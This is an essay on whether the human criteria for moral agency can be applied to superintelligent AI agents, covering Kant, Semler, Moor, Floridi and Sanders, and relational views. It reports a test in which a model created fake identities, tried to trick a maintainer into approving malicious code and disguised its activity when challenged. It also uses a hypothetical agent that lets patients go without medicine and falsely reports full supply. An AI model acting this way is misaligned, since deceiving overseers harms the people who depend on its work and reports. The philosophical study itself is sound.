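# Can the criteria for human moral agency be applied to superintelligent agents?

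## What moral agency is, and what is asked about superintelligent agents

Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear moral responsibility for what one does. Ordinary adult humans are the only beings widely agreed to have it. Philosophers worked out the conditions for moral agency with such adults in mind, then applied them to harder cases, including children, people with psychopathy, companies, some animals and, fairly recently, machines. A superintelligent agent would be an artificial agent far more capable than any human, and none exists yet. The question is whether criteria that fit humans could show that such an agent is, or is not, a moral agent.

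### Agents and patients

In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), the philosopher Jen Semler points out that how we judge the destruction of a house depends on whether a strong gust of wind, a giraffe or a human destroyed it. The wind causes the damage but does not act. The giraffe acts, since it moves about in search of food or safety, but nobody would accuse it of wrongdoing. An adult who destroys the house on purpose does wrong and is answerable to the owner. Toddlers are closer to the giraffe, since they act but, as Semler argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts.

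Causing harm is therefore not enough for moral responsibility, even when a moral agent causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person has what the philosopher Gary Watson calls an excuse, which clears them of blame for one act but doesn't change their status as a moral agent. An exemption, also Watson's term, applies to beings from whom nobody can reasonably demand better behaviour. Denying that a machine is a moral agent means saying that it is exempt, whatever it does.

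A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, such as a giraffe, a toddler or an adult, but not the wind. Most philosophers assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient. In *Agents versus recipients*, Vinit Haksar (1998) doubts that there could be an exception, unless "moral agent" has a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. Semler sees no obvious reason to rule out an exception. This matters for machines because a system might feel nothing, so that nobody could hurt it, and still do wrong. Showing that a machine cannot suffer is therefore not enough to show that it cannot be a moral agent.

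Legal standing is also separate from moral agency. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, though philosophers still dispute whether it is a moral agent. Willem Fourie (2026) distinguishes the two in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* because a legal system could make an AI system liable for damage without anyone having established that it acts for moral reasons.

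### One term, several meanings

Philosophers have used "moral agency" in several senses, of which Semler counts eight. For Haksar, moral agents are accountable for at least some of their conduct, have duties, and are open to praise and blame. For Watson, they are beings that can act competently in moral matters, and he adds that they govern themselves and answer to others. Nomy Arpaly does not define the term. She writes about moral worth, meaning how much praise or blame a person deserves for a particular act, so readers have to infer what kind of being could deserve either.

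These features usually occur together in a healthy adult, so the differences between them are easy to miss, but an agent can have some without the others. A program that ranked emergency patients as well as a good doctor would be competent in a moral matter, but few people would think it owed anyone an apology for a mistake. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collectives and moral agency* (1998), Haksar gives the example of a two-year-old. Adults tell the child that it ought not to kill, and may punish it if that does some good, but they do not think it deserves to suffer for what it has done, as they might think Stalin does. Watson's own example is a man whose wretched upbringing left him with cruel values. His cruelty expresses who he is, but it may be unfair to hold him to standards he had little chance to learn.

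Whether a being counts as a moral agent can depend on which meaning of the term is used. Timothy Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, draws on Arpaly's work for a basic sense, in which a moral agent needs only the ability to act out of good or ill will. Nailer argues that this requires desires about what goes on in other minds, and he tentatively concludes from developmental psychology that children reach this stage at about 18 months. In his stricter sense, a moral agent can guide its behaviour by moral reasons and justify what it did, which children cannot do before about three and a half years. A two-year-old is therefore a moral agent only in the basic sense.

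Haksar notes that some disputes over robots reflect different standards, while others reflect different views of the facts. In a 2020 review that Semler quotes, Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe suspected that many participants in the debate about machines were not discussing the same concept. Semler roughly defines a moral agent as one that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. This definition is demanding enough to make the debate meaningful. Under a much weaker one, the triage program would count as a moral agent, but little would follow from that. Semler's thesis also distinguishes beings whose acts can be wrong from beings that can be blamed for them.

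### The usual criteria

Seven requirements recur in the literature.

- Intentional action: the being does things because of what it believes, wants and intends.
- Moral concepts: it can use ideas such as wrongness, and can tell a moral rule from a mere convention.
- Reasons-responsiveness: it recognises reasons, and would act differently if the reasons were different.
- Moral understanding: it grasps why an act is right or wrong, beyond knowing that it is.
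- Phenomenal consciousness: it has subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be that being.
- Freedom: it controls what it does, which on one common view means that it could have done otherwise.
- Answerability: others can demand an account of its conduct and respond to the account it gives.

Hardly anyone accepts the whole list in its strongest form. Semler defends the first four and argues that phenomenal consciousness is unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the classical notion of a moral agent requires knowledge of the world, control over action, the ability to act on reasons, and the capacity to suffer or feel joy. The Kantian view, which Haksar describes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The inner life and the Kantian view* (1998), is more demanding. It holds that a moral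 agent has an enduring self that can rise above its own character by an effort of will, and that only a being with an inner life can make such an effort. Followers of David Hume require only that conduct flow from the agent's character, with no deeper self behind it. Haksar observes that states and companies could meet this requirement.

Answerability, unlike the other six, involves more than one party. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's description of responsibility as a three-place relation, in which someone is responsible to others for something. A being might have every capacity on the list without being responsible to anyone for anything.

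### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Machines can matter morally without meeting all of these criteria. In 2006, the philosopher James Moor proposed a classification that includes machines that fall short of them. He restated it for general readers in 2009 in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

Ethical impact agents are things whose operation has good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the exploitation of child riders. Implicit ethical agents have safeguards in their design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right sum, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents can identify what is ethically relevant in many kinds of situations and work out a reasonable answer when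 principles conflict. Moor imagines one that distributes disaster aid more fairly than people did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Full ethical agents also make such judgements, but they have consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about something. Moor's standard example is a normal adult human.

Many people draw a bright line between full ethical agents and the other kinds, and they give two arguments for it. The first is that only full ethical agents are agents at all, so the watch and the cash machine are simply tools. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, defends this argument against Moor. The second argument is that no machine could ever acquire the features of a full ethical agent. Moor thought that robot ethics could make progress without settling the matter, and recommended that engineers aim for explicit ethical agents.

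This question is harder to set aside for a superintelligent agent. Great intelligence might well produce an explicit ethical agent, since picking out relevant facts and reconciling principles are cognitive tasks. It is much less clear that intelligence would take a machine over the bright line, because better thinking does not obviously bring consciousness or free will.

### Superintelligence, and three claims about machines

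The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good had already described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human in intellectual activities, including designing machines, and could therefore build even better machines. Some definitions are more demanding than Bostrom's, such as the one Fourie reports, in which an artificial superintelligence surpasses the sum of human intelligence. A superintelligent agent, in Bostrom's sense, also acts on the world in pursuit of goals. None of these definitions includes consciousness, freedom or good character.

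No superintelligent agent exists as of December 2026, although the evaluation organisation METR reported in November that public AI models could succeed about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Forecasts differ by a decade or more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that Patel published later that month, gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Some philosophers doubt that superintelligence is possible at all.

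Writers on machines and moral agency often fail to distinguish three claims that each need a different kind of support: that no present system is a moral agent, that no foreseeable system will be one, and that no machine could ever be one.

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any current AI technology meets the criteria. Semler reaches the same conclusion in more detail. She argues that large language models and systems trained by reward have minimal moral competence, and that they cannot act intentionally because they lack mental states. However, her thesis dates from January 2025, and the systems it examined were much weaker than those of late 2026. Because these conclusions rest on examining particular systems, they have to be checked again as the systems change.

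Predictions about foreseeable systems also depend on guesses about technology, which quickly become outdated. In 2009, Moor wrote that full ethical agents were unlikely "in the foreseeable future, if at all". In the same article, he called even a sophisticated explicit ethical robot futuristic, something found only in films and books. In 2025, Semler granted that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately and appropriately, but denied that this made them moral agents. Moor may still be right about full ethical agents.

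Showing that a machine can never be a moral agent takes more than examining today's machines. It requires an argument that there is at least one genuine criterion nothing artificial could meet. Semler rejects the claim that no machine can qualify, holding that AI systems can be moral agents in principle but that existing ones are not. These two views are consistent, so the failures of present systems prove little about a superintelligent one. People who deny moral agency to superintelligent agents in advance must either argue from the nature of machines or take the practical position that nobody should treat such an agent as a moral agent, whatever it can do.

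### The medicines case

To compare the criteria, suppose that the governments of a continent put a superintelligent agent in charge of distributing medicines. It forecasts demand, places orders and routes shipments far better than the health ministries ever did. Then it knowingly lets one region go short, having forecast the deaths that will follow, and conceals the shortage by reporting full supply to the region's ministry.

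The concealment in the medicines case is plausible. Fourie recounts a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. The model created several fake identities, tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this deception but doubts that any present system is a moral agent. The words "knowingly" and "conceals" need similar caution in the medicines case, because in everyday speech they suggest a mind. They can also mean only that information about the shortage affects the agent's shipments and that the agent keeps this information out of its reports.

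The people who go without medicine are moral patients whatever caused the shortage. A health minister who did what the agent did would have wronged them gravely, while a flood that cut the roads would not have wronged them at all. Whether the agent is closer to the minister or the flood depends on which criteria for moral agency count and whether the agent meets them.

The agent acted intentionally if the medicines did not arrive because it wanted or intended something that the shortage served, but not if the shortage resulted from a calculation with no beliefs or desires behind it. To have moral concepts, the agent must be able to class what it did as wrong, as opposed to below target or against the reporting rules. To test whether it responds to reasons, one would change the facts and see whether it sent the medicines, for example if the expected deaths were ten times higher or the region's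 ministry had pleaded for supplies. Moral understanding requires the agent to grasp why it is wrong to abandon these patients and lie about it, and to be able to apply that understanding to a case unlike any it had met before.

For consciousness, the questions are whether the agent experiences anything when it lets people die, and whether that makes any difference to its responsibility. For freedom, they are whether the agent could have chosen otherwise, and whether the choice is its own or that of its developers, who gave it its goals or set up the training that did. Answerability concerns the region's ministry and the patients' families, who can demand an explanation but may be unable to follow it or check whether it is true. It is also not obvious what they could do to a superintelligent agent that refused to give one.

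## The case for judging superintelligent agents by the human criteria

Anyone deciding whether the minister in the medicines case was to blame would ask whether the minister knew what the shortage would do, understood that what they did was wrong, and would have responded to better reasons. On the position described here, the answers to the same questions settle whether the superintelligent agent is a moral agent. The agent need not resemble a human in other ways, because whatever makes a human a moral agent would also make anything else that had it a moral agent.

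The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Ordinary adult humans are moral agents because they have certain capacities, such as the capacities to act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them.
2. None of these capacities, properly described, includes belonging to a particular species or consisting of a particular material.
3. If two beings do not differ in any respect relevant to moral agency, then either both are moral agents or neither is.
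4. Therefore, any being with these capacities is a moral agent, whatever its species, its material or the extent of its other abilities.

The conclusion applies only if a superintelligent agent has the capacities, and it does not imply that one would. If the agent in the medicines case had no moral concepts, it would be as exempt as the giraffe. The argument also works better for including beings than for excluding them. If certain capacities are enough to make humans moral agents, they should be enough in other beings, but a being without them might qualify in some other way. Using the human criteria to exclude a being therefore also requires showing that there is no other way to qualify.

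### Kant and rational beings

The classic source for this position is Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). Kant reasons that a moral law, if it binds anyone, binds with absolute necessity. It therefore cannot rest on facts about human nature, since humans might have had other needs and feelings. It must rest on the concept of a rational being, and so it applies to every rational being. Kant says that the command not to lie binds all rational beings, not only humans. If the agent is a rational being in Kant's sense, its false reports to the region's ministry would be wrong for the same reason a minister's would be.

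Kant holds that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its own idea of a law, which is what he means by having a will. Having a will is different from being skilled at reaching goals. Kant puts a doctor's instructions for curing a patient on the same level as a poisoner's instructions for killing one, because both only tell someone how to achieve an end they already have. An agent could be so good at following such instructions that it met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, yet never do anything because it thought it right.

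Kant also separates what belongs to moral agents as such from what belongs to humans. Humans experience the moral law as a command because their inclinations often conflict with it. A being whose will always agreed with reason, which Kant calls a holy will, would be subject to the same law, but the word "ought" would not apply to it. Being subject to morality therefore does not require a struggle to do one's duty. The agent in the medicines case is not a holy will, but a superintelligent agent that never felt tempted would not be exempt from the moral law for that reason.

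The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives a Kantian argument that machines could be moral persons. Rational agents can decide whether to act as morality demands. This ability gives them absolute value, and acting autonomously makes them morally responsible, so any being of this kind is a moral person. The article answers the objection that machines are not human by saying that Kant counts humans as moral agents because they are autonomous. Its further claim is less convincing: machines are becoming more autonomous, so it seems only a matter of time before they reach the moral threshold. A delivery drone that flies without a pilot is autonomous in the engineer's sense, but flying further unsupervised doesn't bring it closer to autonomy in Kant's sense, which means governing oneself by moral principles.

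### Relevant differences

One can accept the third premise without accepting the rest of Kant's philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must justify it. They say that denying this would make ethics implausibly arbitrary. They add that some artificial beings could have no such difference from humans, and conclude that those beings would deserve similar consideration.

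Their argument is about moral patients, but Semler applies the same principle to moral agents. Someone who would blame the minister for the shortage but not the superintelligent agent has to say what the difference is. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this kind of challenge the Difference Test, and think failing it invites suspicion of bias.

They also argue that what a being is made of is not a relevant difference in itself. They imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains that work just as natural ones do, and nobody knows who these people are. Discovering who they are would be no reason to lower their moral status. They also imagine a surgeon who replaces a small part of someone's brain with an artificial part that makes exactly the same contribution to their psychology. The person keeps their rights, and would still have them if the surgeon continued until the whole brain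 was artificial. If the patient were a health minister, it would be hard to say which operation ended their responsibility for their decisions.

Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge that the replacement argument assumes artificial parts could preserve all the relevant psychology, including conscious experience. People who think consciousness needs living tissue will reject that assumption. These arguments are also limited to artificial beings that match humans intellectually and emotionally. A superintelligent agent would not match humans intellectually and might not match them emotionally, so applying the Difference Test would reveal many differences, and we would need a theory of moral agency to decide which ones are relevant.

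### TJ, and how to examine a stranger

Semler approaches that theory through an imaginary extraterrestrial called TJ, who lands on Earth. TJ speaks English and can interact with people, but scientists do not yet understand how TJ works internally. Before TJ is released, a group of philosophers must determine whether TJ is a moral agent. Some people would focus on TJ's similarities to humans and others on the differences, and Semler thinks intuition might reasonably fail here. The philosophers need to know what moral agency requires, whether TJ meets the requirements, and what depends on the answer. They also have to consider whether it would matter if TJ's brain were made of gummy worms or if TJ came from a laboratory.

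Semler's method is criteria-based, so TJ's status depends on TJ's own capacities, not on how humans relate to TJ. It is also functionalist in a broad sense. Different materials must be able to realise each capacity, and there must be some possible way to test for it. "Having two eyes" is a bad criterion because eyes have nothing to do with moral agency, and "being human" is a bad one because it excludes everything else without giving a reason.

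Semler does not claim that adequate tests already exist. The method does not imply that a machine would qualify as a moral agent by passing a Moral Turing Test, in which judges try to tell its moral answers from a person's. Some critics may think that moral agency includes something no test could detect. Semler grants that the method could not identify moral agents in that case, but points out that no competing method could either.

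Kant held that even the strictest self-examination cannot prove that a person acted from duty and not from some hidden self-love, so no human would pass a test that required certainty about motives. People accept weaker evidence about one another, and treating like cases alike means accepting weaker evidence about TJ too. A superintelligent agent is a harder case. People can use evidence about one another partly because most people are not vastly better at managing appearances than those who judge them. An agent that could hide a shortage from a ministry might also work out what its examiners were looking for. The examiners could reasonably want stronger evidence from it than from a minister, while applying the same criteria to both.

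### Three errors in using humans as the benchmark

Any plausible theory has to count ordinary adult humans as moral agents. But Semler warns that relying too heavily on them can lead to three errors.

One mistake is to assume that what is enough for moral agency in humans is necessary for it in every agent. A minister might realise that the shortage was wrong by reflecting on their own motives, but that does not show that a being incapable of such reflection could never realise it. Semler's examples of capacities that may not be necessary are self-consciousness and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Neither belongs among the criteria without a separate argument, and Semler thinks the same of phenomenal consciousness.

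Moral agency is also distinct from things that usually accompany it in humans, such as moral emotions. Guilt could accompany moral agency without being part of it, as sweating accompanies hard physical work, even though most people who had let patients die would feel guilty and others would think worse of anyone who did not.

The remaining error is to assume that all moral agents are alike. They must have something in common, but Semler thinks there may be several types of moral agent, or several ways to become one. TJ might understand why lying is wrong without having had anything like a human childhood.

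All three errors make the criteria too narrow. The criteria can also become too loose if someone keeps removing requirements until machines qualify. Semler tries to avoid this by keeping the traditional concept of a moral agent and asking whether a machine could satisfy it. She calls such views "accommodating". Some of their defenders argue that AI systems could have the necessary capacities, while others argue that they could not.

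### Gordon on moral machines and their rights

The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon starts from similar premises but goes further, arguing that machines whose moral reasoning and decision-making were comparable to those of humans would be full moral agents with moral rights. He takes autonomy and rationality to be the minimum criteria, and says critics cannot exclude machines merely by asserting that machines lack free will. He also holds that public opinion has no bearing on whether a machine has reached the required level, which he considers a factual question.

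Gordon expects some people to reply that a machine belongs to whoever built or bought it. He answers that parents produce their children but do not own them. He thinks that forcing a machine capable of moral reasoning to fight in a war, or to break the law against its declared wishes, would be exploitation. He also argues that mistreating humanlike robots could make people crueller to one another. This last argument would apply equally to robots that were not moral agents, so it adds nothing to the case for moral agency. Gordon accepts that each of his arguments may be insufficient alone, but thinks that they are strong together.

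Moral agency does not by itself imply rights. Exploitation wrongs a being that has interests of its own, and a machine might reason well about morality without having interests. Gordon could therefore be right that such a machine would be a moral agent but wrong that it would have rights. Besides capacities, his threshold includes social ties with humans that lead a robot to develop beyond its original programming. If those ties were essential, TJ would not qualify on arrival, however well TJ reasoned.

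In *Are superintelligent robots entitled to human rights?* (2022), Gordon thinks it quite likely that robots that surpass humans will appear towards the end of this century or somewhat later. He argues that if their greater psychological capacities gave them a higher moral and legal status than typical human adults, they should have human rights too. But it might still be necessary to limit their otherwise justified claims to keep humans from becoming extinct or endangered. Such limits would be consistent with treating like cases alike only if a human who posed the same danger would face comparable limits.

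### More of a moral agent, or only a better-equipped one?

A superintelligent agent could foresee consequences and compare reasons that no human could keep in mind. Whether that would make it more of a moral agent depends on whether moral agency is a threshold, above which all agents are equally moral agents, or a scale with no obvious top. Philosophers have mostly discussed this choice in connection with moral status, or how much consideration a being deserves.

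Allen Buchanan defends a threshold view of moral status. As Nicholas Agar (2012) explains, Buchanan accepts that people might enhance their mental and physical powers but denies that this could raise their moral status, because he thinks there is no category above personhood. This seems to match how people treat one another. Schwitzgebel observes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that we do not normally think more rational people deserve greater moral consideration. If a threshold explains this equality among humans, it might make superhuman beings our equals too.

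Agar disagrees, arguing that "post-persons" with a higher status than ours are possible and that it would be bad to create them. Schwitzgebel describes three ways such a status might arise. First, a being might have so much more of some familiar capacity that it differed from us in kind, not just in degree. Second, it might have a capacity that humans cannot conceive of. A sea turtle can feel pain but cannot consider ethical norms, and humans might similarly lack something just as important. Schwitzgebel admits he can present this possibility only abstractly, which makes it hard to assess. Third, it might be impossible to count a being as either one person or several. If it could split into a hundred copies and later merge, it might for some purposes deserve more consideration than a single human.

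Thresholds can also be criticized as arbitrary, because wherever the line falls, a being just below it has almost as much of the relevant capacity as a being just above. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* responds that crossing the line makes only a moderate difference to moral status. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, concludes that full and equal status must depend on a property that a being either has or lacks, and tentatively suggests phenomenal consciousness. That suggestion would not work for moral agency, since toddlers are conscious but are not moral agents. The capacities that toddlers still have to develop, such as moral understanding, come in degrees.

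A threshold for moral agency still makes sense, even if its exact position is vague. It is the point at which others can reasonably demand that a being act on moral reasons. A being below the threshold is exempt, in Watson's sense, while greater ability above it affects which excuses a being has. A minister who failed to foresee the deaths might plead ignorance, but the superintelligent agent had forecast them. It could be more to blame than the minister for the same shortage without being more of a moral agent, just as a doctor who ignores a patient's symptoms is more to blame than a neighbour who does not recognise them.

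Semler argues that we need the category of moral agent as well as the individual capacities, because it identifies a being's role as a moral actor to whom certain responses are appropriate, and because several capacities may jointly support what none of them supports alone. Even so, being a moral agent would not qualify a being for every job. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler imagines AI systems that act from morality, and not merely in accordance with it, but feel nothing, and she argues that there are still grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions. For example, a continent could accept that the agent allocating its medicines was a moral agent and still have a human decide who goes without.

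### One kind of example

The position depends on separating the traits that make humans moral agents from those they merely happen to have. If there were many undisputed kinds of moral agent, philosophers could look for what they had in common. With only one kind, they are like someone who has seen only wooden boats and wants to know whether a boat has to be made of wood. Looking at more wooden boats will not answer that question, but understanding why boats float might.

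Kant avoids the difficulty by refusing to derive morality from examples. He says nothing could be more fatal to morality, because people must first use moral principles to judge whether an example is a good one. Examples can only show that what the moral law commands is feasible. For Kant, then, it doesn't matter how many kinds of moral agent there are to study.

This answer will satisfy only those who agree that moral agency depends on reason alone. Humeans emphasise emotion, and Aristotelians emphasise character and practical skill. Semler notes that different theories often agree about who is a moral agent but disagree about marginal cases. Ordinary adults have reason, emotion and practical skill, so we cannot tell from them which is essential, whereas a superintelligent agent might have reason without emotion.

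Differences among humans provide some evidence about which human features moral agency requires. Gordon points out that people with congenital analgesia cannot feel physical pain and that many people cannot have children, yet nobody excludes them from the moral community. Moral agency therefore cannot require either ability. But people who cannot feel physical pain can still feel grief and shame, so their case does not show that a moral agent could do without feelings altogether. Comparing humans also cannot show whether a feature that every human moral agent shares is essential.

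A more promising approach is to ask what each capacity contributes to moral agency. For example, any agent, human or not, needs some concept of wrongness to refrain from lying because lying is wrong. That requirement seems to follow from what it is to act for a moral reason, not from anything peculiar to humans. Semler examines action, moral concepts, reasons-responsiveness and moral understanding one at a time in this way.

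Even this approach relies on human judgement about which connections are essential. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that moral intuitions developed when humans were the only species that could reason at a human level. They compare these intuitions to common-sense physics, which works well for throwing stones but fails for very small or very fast things. Physicists can correct common sense with good theories, but moral philosophers test their theories partly against the intuitions that are in doubt. Schwitzgebel and Garza see a partial solution if moral facts depend in part on our best reflective judgements, since that would limit how wrong careful people could be.

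These doubts weaken the case for excluding a superintelligent agent more than the case for including one. An agent that met every requirement on the longest list of human criteria, including any that merely reflect accidental features of humans, would have a strong claim to be a moral agent. But if it lacked one disputed requirement, it might be missing either something essential to moral agency or just a feature particular to humans.

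Even the longest list may be incomplete, because philosophers had no reason to write down conditions that every human meets. In *How Robots and Monsters Might Break Human Moral Systems* (2015), Schwitzgebel argues that our moral systems presuppose a community of stably distinct individuals with roughly equal cognitive and emotional capacities. He also reports Peter Hankins's view that blame requires a kind of personal identity over time, which robots might not have. Suppose that, the day after causing the shortage, the medicines agent splits into a thousand copies that all remember the decision, and some of them later merge with other systems. The agent may have met all the usual criteria when it acted, but it is unclear which of its successors the patients' families should blame, or whether they should divide the blame. A defender of the human criteria can add a requirement that the agent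 be a single, lasting individual, since that condition does not mention species or material either. But other conditions may go unnoticed until someone meets an agent that fails one.

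## The case for different criteria, or for none

Some philosophers think that adding conditions to the human criteria will not help, because criteria drawn from humans are unsuitable for judging machines. Some propose instead criteria that a machine could meet without having a mind, while others doubt that any list of capacities can settle who is a moral agent. A few writers suggest that humans fall short of the proper standard, or that human concepts are too narrow for a being far more capable than we are.

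### Floridi and Sanders on "mind-less morality"

Nobody can look inside a machine and see whether it has free will or real intentions. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines moral agency without requiring either.

They begin with the "level of abstraction", which is a choice of what to observe about a thing. Suppose three people are discussing a car. One mentions its anti-theft device and its single previous owner, another says that the engine is not the original, and the third complains about the price of spare parts. All three may be describing it correctly, as an owner, a mechanic and an insurer would. Whether something is an agent also depends on what we observe, so anyone who calls it one should state the level they are using. Some levels suit a given purpose better than others, so not every answer is equally good.

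If we observe only that a thing affects its surroundings, we can't distinguish a person from an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders therefore add three conditions for being an agent.

- Interactivity: the thing and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without directly responding to something outside it.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

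On their account, a moral agent is an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching two carers, H and W, one human and one artificial, through a hospital security camera. Both respond to a patient's condition, make their own decisions and revise their methods after successes and failures. H kills the patient, whereas W cures her. If we cannot tell which carer is human, they argue, we should accept that both are moral agents.

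The last step is to define what makes an agent good or evil. People choose a quantity they can calculate from what they observe, and decide how much of it they will tolerate. An agent is good if it always stays within that limit and evil if it ever exceeds it. For an email filter, the quantity could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. People still have to use their own ethical judgement to set the limit.

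Floridi and Sanders apply all this to Menace, a device that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to learn noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 board positions, and the coloured beads in a box represent the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random to choose each move. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for every move it made. If it draws, the operator doubles the beads for those moves, and if it wins, quadruples them. After enough games, Menace can no longer pick a losing move.

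Someone who watches one game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose its own moves, but cannot see it learn. At that level it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptive. Over a long series of games its play improves, so someone who watches the whole series would count it as an agent. But anyone who also looks in the boxes and reads the operator's instructions will find a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at this level Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

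To give Menace a moral role, they imagine it as the hidden opponent in a commercial computer game. If it kept losing, players would win too easily and the product might fail. Let T be the number of games after which Menace never loses again, and T₀ the highest value of T that people will accept. Menace behaves ethically if T is no greater than T₀, and unethically otherwise.

Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame software. They call an agent accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Oedipus tried not to kill his father but killed him anyway, so he is accountable but not responsible. An accountable machine may need to be repaired, isolated or deleted, much like an infected file. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people draw a similar line. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New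 Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) cites work by Kneer and Stuart, which found that people tend to call the actions of simple AI systems wrongful but reserve blame for systems that can understand others' mental states.

### Has the concept changed?

Many philosophers will think that a theory that can count Menace, a set of matchboxes, as a moral agent is no longer about moral agency. According to *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, it is comparatively uncontroversial that anything subject to moral standards is morally responsible for its behaviour under them. Menace isn't responsible for anything, so on this understanding it isn't a moral agent at any level of abstraction.

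Floridi and Sanders reply that their critics reduce all moral evaluation to questions of responsibility. Parents correct children who are too young to be responsible, and a search-and-rescue dog does good even though it thinks it is playing a game. The wider concept of moral agency is also useful when software does harm. Large teams build software from parts that other people wrote, so it may not make sense to blame any individual. Investigators can still identify the program as the source of the harm and change it.

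This reply shows that we need a way to evaluate things we cannot blame, but not that we should call them moral agents. Moor's term "ethical impact agent" already covers Menace without suggesting that it acts for moral reasons. Semler's "deontic moral agents" can act wrongly without being responsible, but even they must be capable of intentional action.

Making agency depend on the observer also causes trouble. According to *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a system may look like a moral agent to its users while its designers can see the table of instructions that controls it. If the system cannot modify that table, it is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. A superintelligent agent might see us as the designers see such a system. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether science could ever model a human as an automaton with known states and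 rules. If a superintelligent agent built such a model, humans would no longer look adaptive at its level of abstraction, and so would not be agents. Floridi and Sanders could reply that this is the wrong level for moral purposes, but they would then need to explain which level is right, and the obvious answer is one that shows whether a being can understand and act on reasons.

### Sullins on robot carers

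The philosopher John Sullins builds on their approach but requires more. In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), he argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person if it meets three conditions. It must be autonomous in the engineer's sense that nobody else directly controls it. Its behaviour must be so complex that we have to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. And its behaviour must make sense only if we assume that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

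Sullins's example is a robot that looks after elderly people. He argues that a human nurse is a moral agent, and that a robot doing the same work would be one too if it acted without direct control, seemed to act deliberately, and understood the health system's responsibility to its patient. The robot's beliefs about its duties may be "merely apparent", as long as they guide how it deals with moral problems. Sullins acknowledges that nobody had built such a machine when he wrote. He thinks less capable robots could deserve some moral consideration, but that people should not use them as though they were full moral agents.

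These conditions exclude Menace, because we can explain why a bead came out of a box without mentioning duties. One can still object that appearances are not enough. Sullins notes how easily people attribute human qualities to robots. A machine might seem devoted to its patients only because its makers trained it to keep customers satisfied, and an observer who knew this could explain its behavior without assuming a sense of duty. Sullins thinks it is unfair to demand real beliefs, since nobody can prove that other humans have intentions in the strongest sense either. That is true, but we have other evidence about humans, including that they are built like us.

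Autonomy is also in dispute. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* presents the argument that robots are products of engineering and so cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. Sullins answers a similar argument by pointing out that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human goals too.

### Relations before capacities

David Gunkel's *The Machine Question* (2012) is more sceptical about criteria in general. Gunkel examines how definitions of a moral agent have included and excluded different beings over time, and argues that any definition based on a set of characteristics will exclude something. He is particularly critical of consciousness as a test, because it has no settled definition and we have no direct access to any mind except our own. He ends by doubting that machines can fit the division into agents and patients at all, and suggests that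 moral thinking should start from the relation between beings.

Mark Coeckelbergh also takes a relational view, arguing that we cannot evaluate a technology apart from the human practices it belongs to. A care robot, for example, might be a piece of equipment to its manufacturer and a companion to the person who lives with it. On a relational account, this difference matters morally. Both philosophers have written much about whether robots deserve moral consideration, so their views apply more easily to moral patients than to moral agents.

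The extraterrestrial TJ is a problem for this approach because people need to know whether they can hold TJ responsible before they have any relations with TJ. If they wait for relations to develop, the answer may depend on what TJ looks like. Slave-owning societies are a worse example. They denied enslaved people many kinds of standing, but those people were moral agents throughout. If moral agency depended only on how a community treated someone, it is hard to see how these societies could have been mistaken.

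A relational philosopher can reply that lists of capacities have been just as useful to prejudiced people, who could always claim that the group they despised lacked reason. That is a good reason to distrust whoever applies the list, but someone wrongly excluded can at least disprove the claim by showing that they reason. A purely relational account gives them less to appeal to. In his review of Gunkel's book, the philosopher Colin Allen also criticised the book's indecisive answer to its own question.

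### Which practices should machines join?

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate is stuck between philosophers who insist that moral agency requires mental states and those who accept functional substitutes, and that the dispute makes little practical difference. They recommend asking instead how far artificial entities should take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility.

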